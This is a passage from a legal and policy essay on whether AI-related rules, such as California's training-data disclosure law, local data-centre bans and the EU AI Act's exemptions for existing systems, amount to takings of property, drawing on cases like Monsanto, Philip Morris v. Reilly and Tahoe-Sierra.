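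xAI's bolder theory is that disclosure destroys this property outright, so California must pay however useful the summaries are to the public. It relies on a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court found a taking because California had made farms admit union organisers. The farmers lost part of their right to keep people out. xAI argues that the right to keep others out is central to owning a trade secret, so a company that has to publish one loses its property entirely.

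Hattingh doubts xAI's claim will succeed. xAI would have to show that the summary itself reveals a trade secret, not just a clue about one. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without explaining a new method of filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries, and Hattingh thinks that level of detail would very rarely amount to a trade secret.

xAI's other theory uses the *Penn Central* test and concentrates on investment-backed expectations. The company began developing models in March and April 2023, and a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. xAI says it invested in the belief that state and federal law would protect its secrets, and that reaching back to 2022 made the surprise worse. It adds that the law mainly helps competitors, because ordinary customers care how well a model works and can't learn much from a description of its data.

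Hattingh replies that states have long required companies to disclose information, including the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. He adds that no tradition protected summaries of AI training data, and that a company entering a new industry should have expected regulation. This is a reasonable defense of a rule that requires a summary. But it would go too far if it covered every later demand, because companies in a new industry would then have no protected expectations.

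### The March ruling and the appeal

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general. The company described how AI developers compete over data but did not allege that it used unique datasets, had much more or less data than its rivals, or cleaned the data in a distinctive way. Its complaint acknowledged that many developers use some of the same datasets. Courts in that region require a company to describe a secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in its field. xAI could try again with more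 detail, and courts can seal such evidence so that the lawsuit doesn't reveal the secret.

xAI came closer with its argument that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on that point, but not a likelihood. He also rejected its claim that the law was too vague.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The lower court has paused the case in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

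The closest precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), about an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set their prices. The companies can mark information as a trade secret, and the state may then publish it only if the public interest requires disclosure. The court rejected their takings claim. As the law blog Inverse Condemnation explains, the court applied the *Penn Central* balancing test rather than treating publication as an automatic taking. It then held that drug companies could not reasonably expect secrecy in such a heavily regulated industry.

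That decision is a serious obstacle to xAI's bolder theory. xAI has more room to argue about expectations, because AI was lightly regulated in 2023 and AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark anything as confidential. The drug companies had also challenged the whole law in their case, so they had to show that every disclosure under it would be a taking. According to the newsletter Part of the Appeal, this effectively doomed their claim. But in its takings claim, xAI challenges AB 2013 only as it applies to xAI.

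The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and xAI filed a brief supporting them. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether to take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

### What the law had promised Monsanto

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the only case in which the Supreme Court has decided whether a government took a trade secret. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental research that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to sell pesticides. The EPA wanted to publish some of this research and to use it when judging competitors' applications, which would save the competitors the cost of repeating it.

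The Court held that the research could be property, but that Monsanto's right to payment for each piece depended on the law in force when the company submitted it.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Could publishing or using the data be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
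| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data, and use data for competitors on stated terms | No |

For its earliest data, Monsanto relied on a general law that made it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority. The Court did not read that law as a promise that the EPA would keep the data secret or refuse to use it. After September 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether selling a pesticide was worth the loss of secrecy. The government had given an explicit assurance only in the middle period, and later wanted to break that assurance.

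xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) uses *Monsanto* against the Ninth Circuit. Pesticide makers were heavily regulated too, it argues, yet the Court protected their expectations. That shows that regulation alone doesn't defeat a claim. But the Court protected those expectations because of a specific promise, and xAI has nothing similar. It relies on general laws that let companies sue people who steal their secrets. Those laws do not obviously promise that a state will never require disclosure.

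xAI does have one advantage over Monsanto, which chose to give its research to the government in exchange for permission to sell. California can say that publishing a summary is likewise the price of doing business in the state. Hattingh considers this defence much weaker for models already released, because their developer can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of California.

If a court sorted xAI's models by date, as the Court sorted Monsanto's data, xAI would probably be left with a small claim. It gave Grok-1 a limited release in November 2023, before the bill was introduced. It released Grok-2 in August 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor signed it. xAI's expectation of secrecy was therefore strongest for Grok-1, but by 2026 the data behind such an old model was probably worth little to competitors. xAI would have a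 better claim if it had used the same secret sources or methods for its newer models.

### The tobacco law that fell

The strongest precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to health. The companies argued that the lists would help competitors copy their recipes. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck down the requirement by two votes to one.

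The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Bruce Selya thought that publication was an automatic taking because it would destroy the secret completely. Judge Juan Torruella applied *Penn Central* and found that the companies reasonably expected secrecy and could suffer a very large loss. He also thought that a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before destroying a valuable secret.

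Selya's opinion supports xAI's first theory, but no majority adopted it, and the Ninth Circuit has since rejected that approach. Torruella's opinion is easier for other courts to follow, but it helps xAI less because a broad summary of training data reveals much less than a list of each cigarette brand's ingredients. For example, saying that a model was trained on public web pages and licensed books is closer to saying that a cigarette contains tobacco and flavourings than to listing its ingredients.

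According to Musser, the First Circuit struck down the whole requirement because Massachusetts had provided no way to compensate the companies. xAI also complains that AB 2013 provides no way to compensate companies. But the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should not usually block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. California could argue that xAI should publish first and claim compensation later. xAI would answer that nobody can make the information secret again, and that its value would be hard to prove.

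### How to write a safer disclosure rule

Based on these cases, Musser advises lawmakers not to promise secrecy for information that developers must submit to get a licence or some other benefit. The law should state from the start what the government may publish and when. A developer that submits its data on those terms would be in Monsanto's position after September 1978.

He also recommends arbitration to set the value of lost secrets. Under the 1978 pesticide law, a competitor that wanted to use another company's research often had to offer payment, and an arbitrator set the amount if the two companies could not agree. The Supreme Court required Monsanto to go through arbitration before suing the government for any shortfall. Musser thinks a similar process would make courts less likely to strike down an AI law or to question the amount a developer received.

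An arbitrator would have to base compensation on the secret's value rather than the cost of discovering it. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a better way to filter data and expects it to bring in $300 million of extra profit, spread evenly over 18 months. If publication lets competitors copy the method after six months, the developer loses the other twelve months' profit, or $200 million. To claim that money, the developer would have to tell the arbitrator exactly what the secret was, which xAI had not done in court.

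When the EPA used Monsanto's research to approve a competitor's pesticide, that competitor could pay Monsanto. An AI law might not identify a competitor to charge. If a developer has to publish its methods online, every competitor benefits without having to identify itself, so the state would have to pay the award itself or raise the money through a levy on the industry.

The main objection to refusing secrecy is that it may impose an unconstitutional condition. A government can't always require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether. Musser reports that scholars disagree about how this doctrine applies to trade secrets. Some think a company has no takings claim if the law never guaranteed secrecy. Others think a company should not have to give up its property to get a licence.

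The raisin case, *Horne*, gives this objection some force. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that growers had accepted its terms by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court disagreed. It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides and said that selling ordinary food is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. A licence for a model that could help someone build a weapon looks more like permission to sell a pesticide. A court might be less willing to let a state require disclosure of trade secrets as a condition of licensing a program that writes birthday cards, which looks more like selling raisins.

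### Rules that ask for more than a summary

AB 2013 is a fairly weak test of these ideas because it requires so little. A more demanding California bill, AB 412, would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Lawmakers were considering it again in June 2026, and Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objected that much of this information doesn't exist. Where it does, a list of works would reveal more about a developer's choices than a general description of its sources.

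A rule that made developers publish full training details would be much closer to the tobacco case. Competitors could learn which data a developer used, in what proportions and in what order, without paying for the failed experiments behind those choices. The developer would have a strong argument about economic loss under *Penn Central*, and also a strong one about expectations if the rule covered models trained before anyone proposed it.

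Publishing the weights would be even more drastic. In the first worked example, the model was worth $1.2 billion after its owner paid a market rent for the chips. If anyone could run the same model, competition would push its price towards the cost of those chips, and most of the $1.2 billion would disappear. The developer could still use the weights, so the government would deny that it had destroyed all their value. But Judge Selya's reasoning would favour the developer because publication would destroy the secret itself.

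Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would also defeat the purpose of most safety rules. A regulator is more likely to ask for the weights in confidence so that it can test the model, which would leave the secret intact and probably require no compensation. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but Hattingh notes that both laws exempt trade secrets from publication, which avoids much of the problem.

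But a legal guarantee of complete secrecy can become expensive if the regulator later finds something the public needs to know. The developer could cite the middle period in *Monsanto* and demand payment for whatever the regulator published. Lawmakers could limit that risk by promising to protect the weights and training methods while reserving the right to publish safety test results.

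## Bans on data centres already approved or under construction

Local governments in the United States are restricting data centre buildings, the part of AI compute that is hardest to move. In November 2026, voters in the small city of Trenton, Ohio, banned the construction of data centres needing more than 25 megawatts of power. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there. The company had its permits and says it had spent more than $42 million, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

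Prologis sued the city in federal court nine days after the vote. It argues that it has a vested right, which is a right to finish or continue a project under the old rules. Developers usually gain one through a valid permit and substantial spending. If this argument succeeds, Prologis can finish the building despite the ban, whereas a successful takings claim would bring it money.

### How Trenton attracted the project and then banned it

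Trenton's officials had worked hard to attract Prologis. In 2024 the city agreed to sell it 141 acres for about $7.7 million, according to Journal-News' *1 million-square-foot data center proposed for 141 acres in Trenton*. In 2025 the city changed its zoning to allow data centres in the industrial district, and that December it certified that Prologis could use the land for one. In July 2026 it cut the property tax on the project's buildings by 75% for fifteen years, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026).

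Residents petitioned for the ban the same week as the tax cut. The city council kept the proposal off the ballot, saying it needed 820 signatures. On September 1 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that 128 were enough and that the residents had 336, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026). Prologis's local company had joined the case to protect its investment, but the court decided only the election question. No court appears to have ruled on the vested-rights claim by early December.

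About 80% of voters in Trenton supported the city's ban on data centres. The ban also stopped the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon data centre, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). Amazon probably has no vested right to build there, since the land was still outside the city.

The city says it will defend the ban in court, but some residents doubt it will try very hard. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal", as Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*. Their suspicion is understandable, because the council had sold the land, cut the taxes and resisted the vote.

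### How a project vests

States disagree about how far a data centre project must have progressed before the developer is protected from a change in the rules. In most projects, the developer buys the land or gets the owner's consent, then applies for approval under zoning that allows data centres. The city approves the site plan and issues a building permit, and construction begins. Once the building is in use, cities usually let it keep operating even if they later ban new ones.

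| State | What usually fixes the rules for a project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Filing an application that complies with the current rules | Prologis was well past this stage in Trenton |
| Pennsylvania | Filing an application for approval of a development plan | Bethlehem judged a pending project under its old rules |
| Tennessee | Approval of a development plan, or a building permit if no plan is needed | A Nashville board found that the developer DC BLOX had no vested right |
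| California | A building permit, followed by substantial spending | In 1976 a developer that had spent over $2 million lost because it had no building permit |

Ohio's rule, which dates from the state Supreme Court's 1960 decision in *Gibson v. Oberlin*, gives Prologis a strong case. The residents' best reply is to challenge the approvals, because a permit that officials had no power to issue usually creates no vested right. Their lawyers asked the city on November 9 to revoke the zoning certificate, but the city had already rejected one resident's appeal against the site plan in June.

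The $42 million would matter more in a state whose courts consider spending. Oregon courts, for example, compare what the developer has spent with the expected cost of the whole project. By a common rule of thumb, a data centre costs around $10 million per megawatt excluding chips, so 250 megawatts would cost $2.5 billion. On that estimate, Prologis had spent less than 2% of the total, although it calls the project "substantially constructed". The share would be higher if Prologis is building only the shell and its tenant is paying for the electrical and cooling equipment.

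Courts also give less weight to money a developer spends after learning that the rules may change. In August, Prologis's company told the Ohio Supreme Court that it had spent $38 million (Beasley, 2026, *Court allows construction company to argue for data center*), so it spent roughly $4 million of the later figure after the residents had filed their petition. Work was still under way in mid-November (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*).

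If Prologis loses, the ban will probably cost it less than it has spent on the site, unless it expected a large profit. The land would still have value as a site for a factory or a data centre of up to 25 megawatts, and some of the site work might be useful for either. But the developer K-Nova, which is fighting a village moratorium elsewhere in Ohio, says its land is legally restricted to data centres, according to the Scioto Post. If so, a ban would leave the land with no permitted use.

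Vesting rules affect what developers do while lawmakers are still debating a ban. Under the Californian rule, where spending creates the right to build, developers have a reason to start construction before the vote, even when it would be wiser to wait. Under the Ohio rule, they only need to file an application. This leads to less wasted construction but may exempt many more projects, because any developer can file.

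### Projects that had only reached the application stage

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a dispute by applying its old rules. The city adopted new zoning for data centres in October 2026, after developers had submitted plans for one on a nearly seven-acre industrial site. The planning commission approved the plans 5–0 on November 12, and its chairman said its job was to judge the application under the old ordinance. Boyle Construction, one of the developers, said they would also try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible. The project still needed state approvals for sewers and stormwater before it could get building permits, which gave them a practical reason to try.

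Ohio's early vesting rule has not prevented disputes. The New York developer Thor Equities submitted a site plan to the city of Urbana in February 2026, and a month later the council passed a 12-month pause on data centres. Thor sued in June, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). In Lordstown, another developer applied before the village passed a ban, but the village's lawyer said the application was too thin to review, according to WFMJ's *Developer takes fight over Lordstown data center to Ohio Supreme Court* (2025). If filing fixes the rules, developers and local governments will argue about what counts as a proper application. The state's Supreme Court refused to dismiss the Lordstown case in December 2025, and the village then told the court it had repealed the ban, according to WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal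 action in Ohio Supreme Court*.

DC BLOX has had less success in Tennessee, where it wants to build next to the Nashville Zoo. In August 2026 it sued the city over a moratorium on data-centre permits. A federal judge largely dismissed the suit in October, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that this was partly because the company had described its property interest inconsistently. The company could refile, so the ruling did not settle whether the moratorium was lawful. xAI had a similar difficulty in California, where the judge also wanted to know exactly what property the company was trying to protect.

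The city had also adopted permanent rules for data centres in late July, before DC BLOX sued. Even after the moratorium expired, it was unclear whether the company could build under the earlier rules. The city's zoning administrator thought it could, because it had applied before the new rules passed. The Board of Zoning Appeals overruled him on December 3, as Montesinos (2026) reported in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*. The zoo had argued that DC BLOX needed an issued building permit, which it didn't have. The company replied that it had a vested right to use the land for a data centre, even without a building permit. The board's chairman called the state law "weirdly written", according to Focal News' *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). DC BLOX can appeal, and a court might well read the law differently.

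### Temporary bans

In May 2026 the county commissioners of Hill County, Texas, approved a data centre moratorium of up to a year, apparently the first by any county in the state. On May 27 the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million. The company said it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a project worth more than $80 million, according to Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*. On June 4 the commissioners voted unanimously to end the moratorium and give developers a checklist of requirements instead.

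The developer had asked for more than the reported value of its whole project, so a court might well have awarded much less. But a rural county can't easily take that chance. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that such suits cost developers fairly little but are expensive for local governments to defend (*Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim*, 2026). Hill County's legal position was also weak, because Texas counties, unlike cities, usually can't block development. The county's top official, Shane Brassell, still called the moratorium a success, saying that it had given the county time to write the checklist and that some less desirable projects had left.

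The Takings Clause would probably not have helped RCM Hill much. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency had banned building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan to protect the lake. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the owners were not automatically entitled to compensation, because it considered the whole life of the property, not only the period of the ban.

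If a moratorium delays the sale of a $10 million site by a year, it costs the owner about 7% at an interest rate of 8%, because $10 million next year is worth about $9.3 million today. The Court also worried that governments would rush their decisions or stop planning if they had to pay for every delay. Owners can still sue under the *Penn Central* balancing test, and the Court suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year. That suggestion may help explain why Urbana and Hill County both chose twelve months or less.

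However, a temporary ban can permanently damage a data centre project. RCM Hill said the pause threatened its ability to meet the requirements for connecting to the Texas grid. If a developer loses its place in the queue for power, its project may be worth little when the ban ends. That developer would have a better argument than the landowners at Lake Tahoe had, although a court might rule that a place in a queue isn't property.

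Developers have mostly relied on other arguments. They say moratoria unfairly target them and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. If they win, they can start building, which is usually worth more to them than compensation for a year's delay.

### Arizona and Oregon, where owners can demand payment

Arizona gives landowners much stronger protection than the US Constitution does. Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, entitles owners to compensation when a new land-use law reduces both their existing rights to use their land and the land's market value. The loss doesn't have to reach any minimum percentage, and the owner doesn't need to have built anything or applied for a permit. Suppose a site is worth $30 million because the city's industrial zoning allows data centres there. If the city bans them and the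 site's value falls to $12 million, the owner can demand $18 million.

The city then has 90 days to settle before the owner can sue. It can pay, repeal its law or promise not to enforce it on that land. The promise passes to whoever buys the land, so a data-centre company could buy an exempt site later. The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* calls the state law a "costly hurdle" for local efforts to limit data centres. The state law can affect a council's decision even if nobody files a claim, because council members have to consider what the city might have to pay before they vote.

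An owner can't claim compensation under the law for a rule that was in force when they acquired the land, or for one that federal law requires. A city that refuses to rezone farmland for a data centre owes nothing either, because the farmer never had a right to build one. Cities can also ask an owner to give up future claims in return for a rezoning.

The most important exception covers rules that protect public health and safety, including pollution control. A city might use it for limits on noise or diesel generators, but it would be hard to use for a ban meant to keep electricity bills down. In a 2012 case over Sedona's ban on short-term rentals, an Arizona appeals court held that the city had to show, rather than simply declare, that the rule's main purpose was to protect health and safety.

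Oregon voters passed a similar law before Arizona did, in 2004. Measure 37 let owners claim compensation for land-use rules adopted after they or their family had acquired the land. It applied to rules adopted decades earlier, so it covered many more than Arizona's law. Governments could pay the claim or waive the rule. By late 2007 owners had filed roughly 6,800 claims with the state, seeking nearly $20 billion, or about $2.9 million per claim. State and local governments waived the rules in almost every valid case and paid almost nothing.

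The owners' figures were probably much too high. The economist William Jaeger explained in *The Effects of Land-Use Regulations on Property Values* (2006) that an exemption for one owner can be worth far more than the rule cost them. Suppose a plot is worth $1.0 million under a rule that bans house building. Without the rule, many building plots would be for sale and this one would be worth $1.5 million. If only this owner is exempt, building plots stay scarce and this one is worth $3.0 million. The rule cost the owner $0.5 million, but an owner who compares the plot's value with and without a personal exemption will ask for $2.0 million.

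The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a law limited every developer's compute but exempted one company, that company could charge far more than it did before the law. So its lost profit under the limit should be measured against a market where its rivals are also free of the limit.

Many Oregon voters disliked the results. An owner with a waiver could build a subdivision while the neighbours were still bound by the old rules. In November 2007, 62% of voters approved Measure 49, which replaced most of the waivers with a right to build a few houses and ended claims for commercial and industrial projects. Owners who had already started building under a waiver could finish only if they had a vested right, so Oregon's courts had to decide how much construction was enough to create one.

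Measure 37 was meant to make governments pay for the losses they caused, and Kaplow's critics might have expected it to cure fiscal illusion. It was a weak test of that idea because governments could waive the rule instead of paying. Waivers may be tolerable when a rule protects a view of farmland. But if a law let officials choose between paying and waiving a rule on a dangerous AI system, it would probably lead to grandfathering, even if its drafters wanted compensation.

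Colorado's vested rights law offers an alternative by letting a local government stop an approved project if it compensates the developer for costs since the approval, but not for the fall in the land's value. It owes nothing if it discovers a serious hazard on or near the site that nobody could reasonably have discovered before the approval. These rules keep compensation predictable and leave some of the risk with the developer.

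### What a limit on compute would change

Trenton was part of a national trend. On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to figures from the election website Ballotpedia that Giella reports. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres.

Few of these votes had much to do with the dangers of AI. Residents of Trenton complained about noise, water, air pollution and electricity bills, and most of the other local bans have similar motives. A data centre that only stored photographs would use power and water too. The votes don't show that the public would accept a safety rule that made AI services worse or more expensive, since a town that bans a data centre can still use chatbots that run elsewhere.

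Trenton's ban nevertheless limits compute only at a single site. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 25 megawatts can run about 12,500 chips and 250 megawatts about 125,000. But a developer can put the remaining chips in the next county, or link several smaller sites. A town that wanted less noise would still get it, but a limit meant for safety would fail. A safety limit would therefore need to cover at least the whole country, and probably count each developer's chips across all its sites.

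After a local ban, a developer can install its chips elsewhere. A national limit would also reduce the value of the chips, so the owner of a half-built data centre could not recover much by moving.

Vested rights would protect that owner less against Congress than against Trenton, because they mostly limit local governments and a city's zoning permit does not guarantee that federal law will stay the same. Congress could apply a cap to data centres under construction, and the owner would have to rely on the Constitution to challenge it. A limit on large training runs would be even harder to challenge, because the building would remain standing and could still run permitted models. Like the owner of the fishing trawler, the data centre's owner would keep its property but lose permission to use it in the most profitable way.

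Arizona's law would probably not apply to a limit on training either, since such a limit regulates the use of computers rather than land. It would be more likely to apply to a state cap on the size of data centres. The state could invoke the exception for health and safety, but after the Sedona case it would need evidence that large data centres make dangerous AI more likely. That evidence would concern the models rather than the site, and courts have had little reason to consider such evidence in zoning cases.

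The choice of vesting rule could decide whether a cap works. Suppose a country has 10 gigawatts of data centres in operation, another 5 under construction and applications for 20 more when lawmakers propose a freeze. If they exempt only existing data centres, capacity stays at 10 gigawatts. If they also protect projects with permits and substantial spending, it can grow to 15. If an application is enough, as in Ohio, it can grow to 35, and developers can file more applications while the legislature debates. Lawmakers who want to protect construction already under way could exempt projects that had a permit and had begun work when the bill was introduced, so that developers would gain nothing by rushing to file before the vote.

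## Exemptions for existing systems in the EU AI Act and the US Clean Air Act

The European Union's AI Act protects existing software much as vested rights protect a half-built data centre. If a high-risk AI system reaches the market before the rules for it apply, its owner can keep selling it without ever meeting them, as long as the design stays much the same. The US Clean Air Act gave existing power plants a similar exemption in 1970, so economists have had decades to study the effects.

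The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or helping the police, and the second is used in products that need safety approval, such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check their training data and allow for human oversight. Before selling a system, they must also show that it meets the requirements through a conformity assessment.

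### What Article 111 exempts

The EU AI Act's exemption is in Article 111, which sets different terms for different kinds of existing AI. The *Article 111* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the current wording beside the original.

| Type of AI | On the market or in use before | Has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | December 2, 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
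| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By August 2, 2030, or earlier after a significant change |
| Parts of large EU databases, such as those for border control | August 2, 2027 | By December 31, 2030 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2, 2025 | By August 2, 2027 |
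| Systems that generate text, images, sound or video | August 2, 2026 | By December 2, 2026, with the duty to mark their output as AI-made |

The Act's outright bans, for example on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, apply to old and new systems alike.

Only the first two exemptions have no end date. The European Commission's *Recital 177*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies them by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users. But the need for time to adapt justifies only a temporary exemption. The preamble explains the 2030 deadline for public authorities by their public accountability, but a biased hiring tool does just as much harm to a rejected applicant when the employer is a private company.

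### How the Digital Omnibus enlarged the exempt group

Under the original Act, the rules for sensitive uses would have applied from August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

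For products, the start of the rules moved back one year, but the cutoff for the exemption moved back two. The old Article 111 used August 2, 2026 as the cutoff for every high-risk system, so a diagnostic device launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027. The new wording sets each group's cutoff at the day its rules start to apply, which for products is now August 2, 2028. That device is therefore exempt, and so is one launched in July 2028.

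The Omnibus's preamble also says that if a company has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a given type and model before the cutoff, it can go on selling units of the same type without further certification while the design remains unchanged. This makes sense for a mass-produced machine. For online software, the closest equivalent to a unit is probably one customer's installation, so a company that signs up a single employer in November 2027 might be able to add new customers for years.

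Suppose one company launches a tool for ranking job applicants on March 1, 2027, and a rival launches an identical tool a year later. Under the original dates, both tools would have had to comply from their first day. Under the Omnibus, only the first is exempt. Its maker can also redesign it through December 1, 2027 without losing the exemption, because only changes made after that date count. If companies launch 100 high-risk tools like this a month, the sixteen-month delay adds 1,600 tools to the exempt group. If companies also bring forward the launches planned for the following three months, the increase is 1,900.

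The official reason for the delay was that companies had no reliable way to show that they complied. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the process. In a joint opinion published on dataprotection.ro, the EU's data protection bodies accepted that some of these reasons were at least partially objective, but they worried about the effect on fundamental rights.

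In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral called for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission did not agree to a general postponement at the time. That November, however, the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems. The companies eventually got delays of sixteen months for sensitive uses and a year for products, while the main duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

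The lack of standards was a good reason to postpone the duties, but a much weaker reason to exempt more products permanently. Lawmakers could have kept the cutoff at August 2, 2026 and required everything launched after it to comply by December 2027. A company launching in early 2027 might have had to rebuild its product once the standards arrived, but it would have known the Act's basic requirements since 2024 and could have considered them when deciding whether to launch.

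Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He warned that it rewards companies for releasing products early, especially the riskiest ones, which would otherwise face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system released before the cutoff could stay exempt indefinitely.

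Lagodinsky's argument about incentives is sound, but the size of the rush is uncertain. Exempt systems remain subject to European data protection and discrimination law, and a large customer may insist on a compliant product anyway. Fixed dates probably make a rush more likely, because companies can plan to launch just before them. The Commission had wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but Parliament and the Council of member states preferred fixed dates that everyone could plan around.

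### Which updates end the exemption

An exempt system has to comply once its owner makes a significant change, which Recital 177 equates with a "substantial modification". The Act defines a modification as substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose (quoted in Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*).

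This definition fits exempt systems badly, because they may never have had a conformity assessment. A strict regulator could therefore argue that every change was unforeseen. A company could answer that an update can't affect compliance with rules the system never had to meet. The binding text of Article 111 also mentions only changes in design, while Recital 177 adds changes in purpose. An employer that starts using an exempt hiring tool to choose staff for promotion, without altering the software, could argue that the tool is still exempt because its design hasn't changed.

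The preamble offers a few examples. A new operating system or software architecture may be substantial, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, but automatic learning is not if the provider planned it and assessed it in advance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through harder cases for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. He imagines a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants to entry-level jobs. If it starts using the tool to assess existing staff and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the change is probably substantial. He finds it less clear what happens if the retailer:

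- uses the same tool for every job it advertises
- retrains it each year on recent applications
- changes how much weight it gives to each qualification
- receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying general-purpose model.

The last case could determine how long many exemptions survive. A vendor that rents its model from a large developer can't keep its product unchanged forever, because the developer will eventually withdraw the old model. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, the developer controls when the exemption ends. If it doesn't, the product can stay exempt even after the model that makes most of its decisions has been replaced.

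Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system estimates how risky an operation is and passes its score to other systems. An update to the first system can push the others outside the range in which their makers tested them. An exempt system could therefore become less safe even if nobody changed it. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### What the exemption for old power plants did

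The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict national emission standards for new power plants. An existing plant had to meet them only if its owner modified it in a way that increased emissions. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit and install modern pollution controls when it builds a major source of pollution or makes a major modification to an old one. Old plants still had to obey state limits, but these were often much looser.

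A standard that applies only to new plants gives owners a reason to keep old ones. Suppose an old plant costs $30 to produce a megawatt-hour, rising by $1 a year, and a new plant would cost $40. The owner replaces it after ten years. If pollution controls add $5 to the cost of the new plant, the owner waits fifteen years.

Suppose also that the old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, a new plant without controls emits 6, and one with controls emits 1. The standard raises pollution in years eleven to fifteen because the old plant is still running, but over forty years it cuts the total from 280 units to 175. Applying the standard to the old plant immediately would have cut the total to 40. An exemption can therefore lose much of a rule's benefit even when the rule still does more good than harm.

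Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, looked for these effects at 44 privately owned US electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. They estimated that regulation made the utilities' plants about 3.3 years older on average, an increase of roughly a quarter, but found that the extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Many exempt plants were still fairly young in 1983, so the study could not capture what happened when owners kept them for fifty years.

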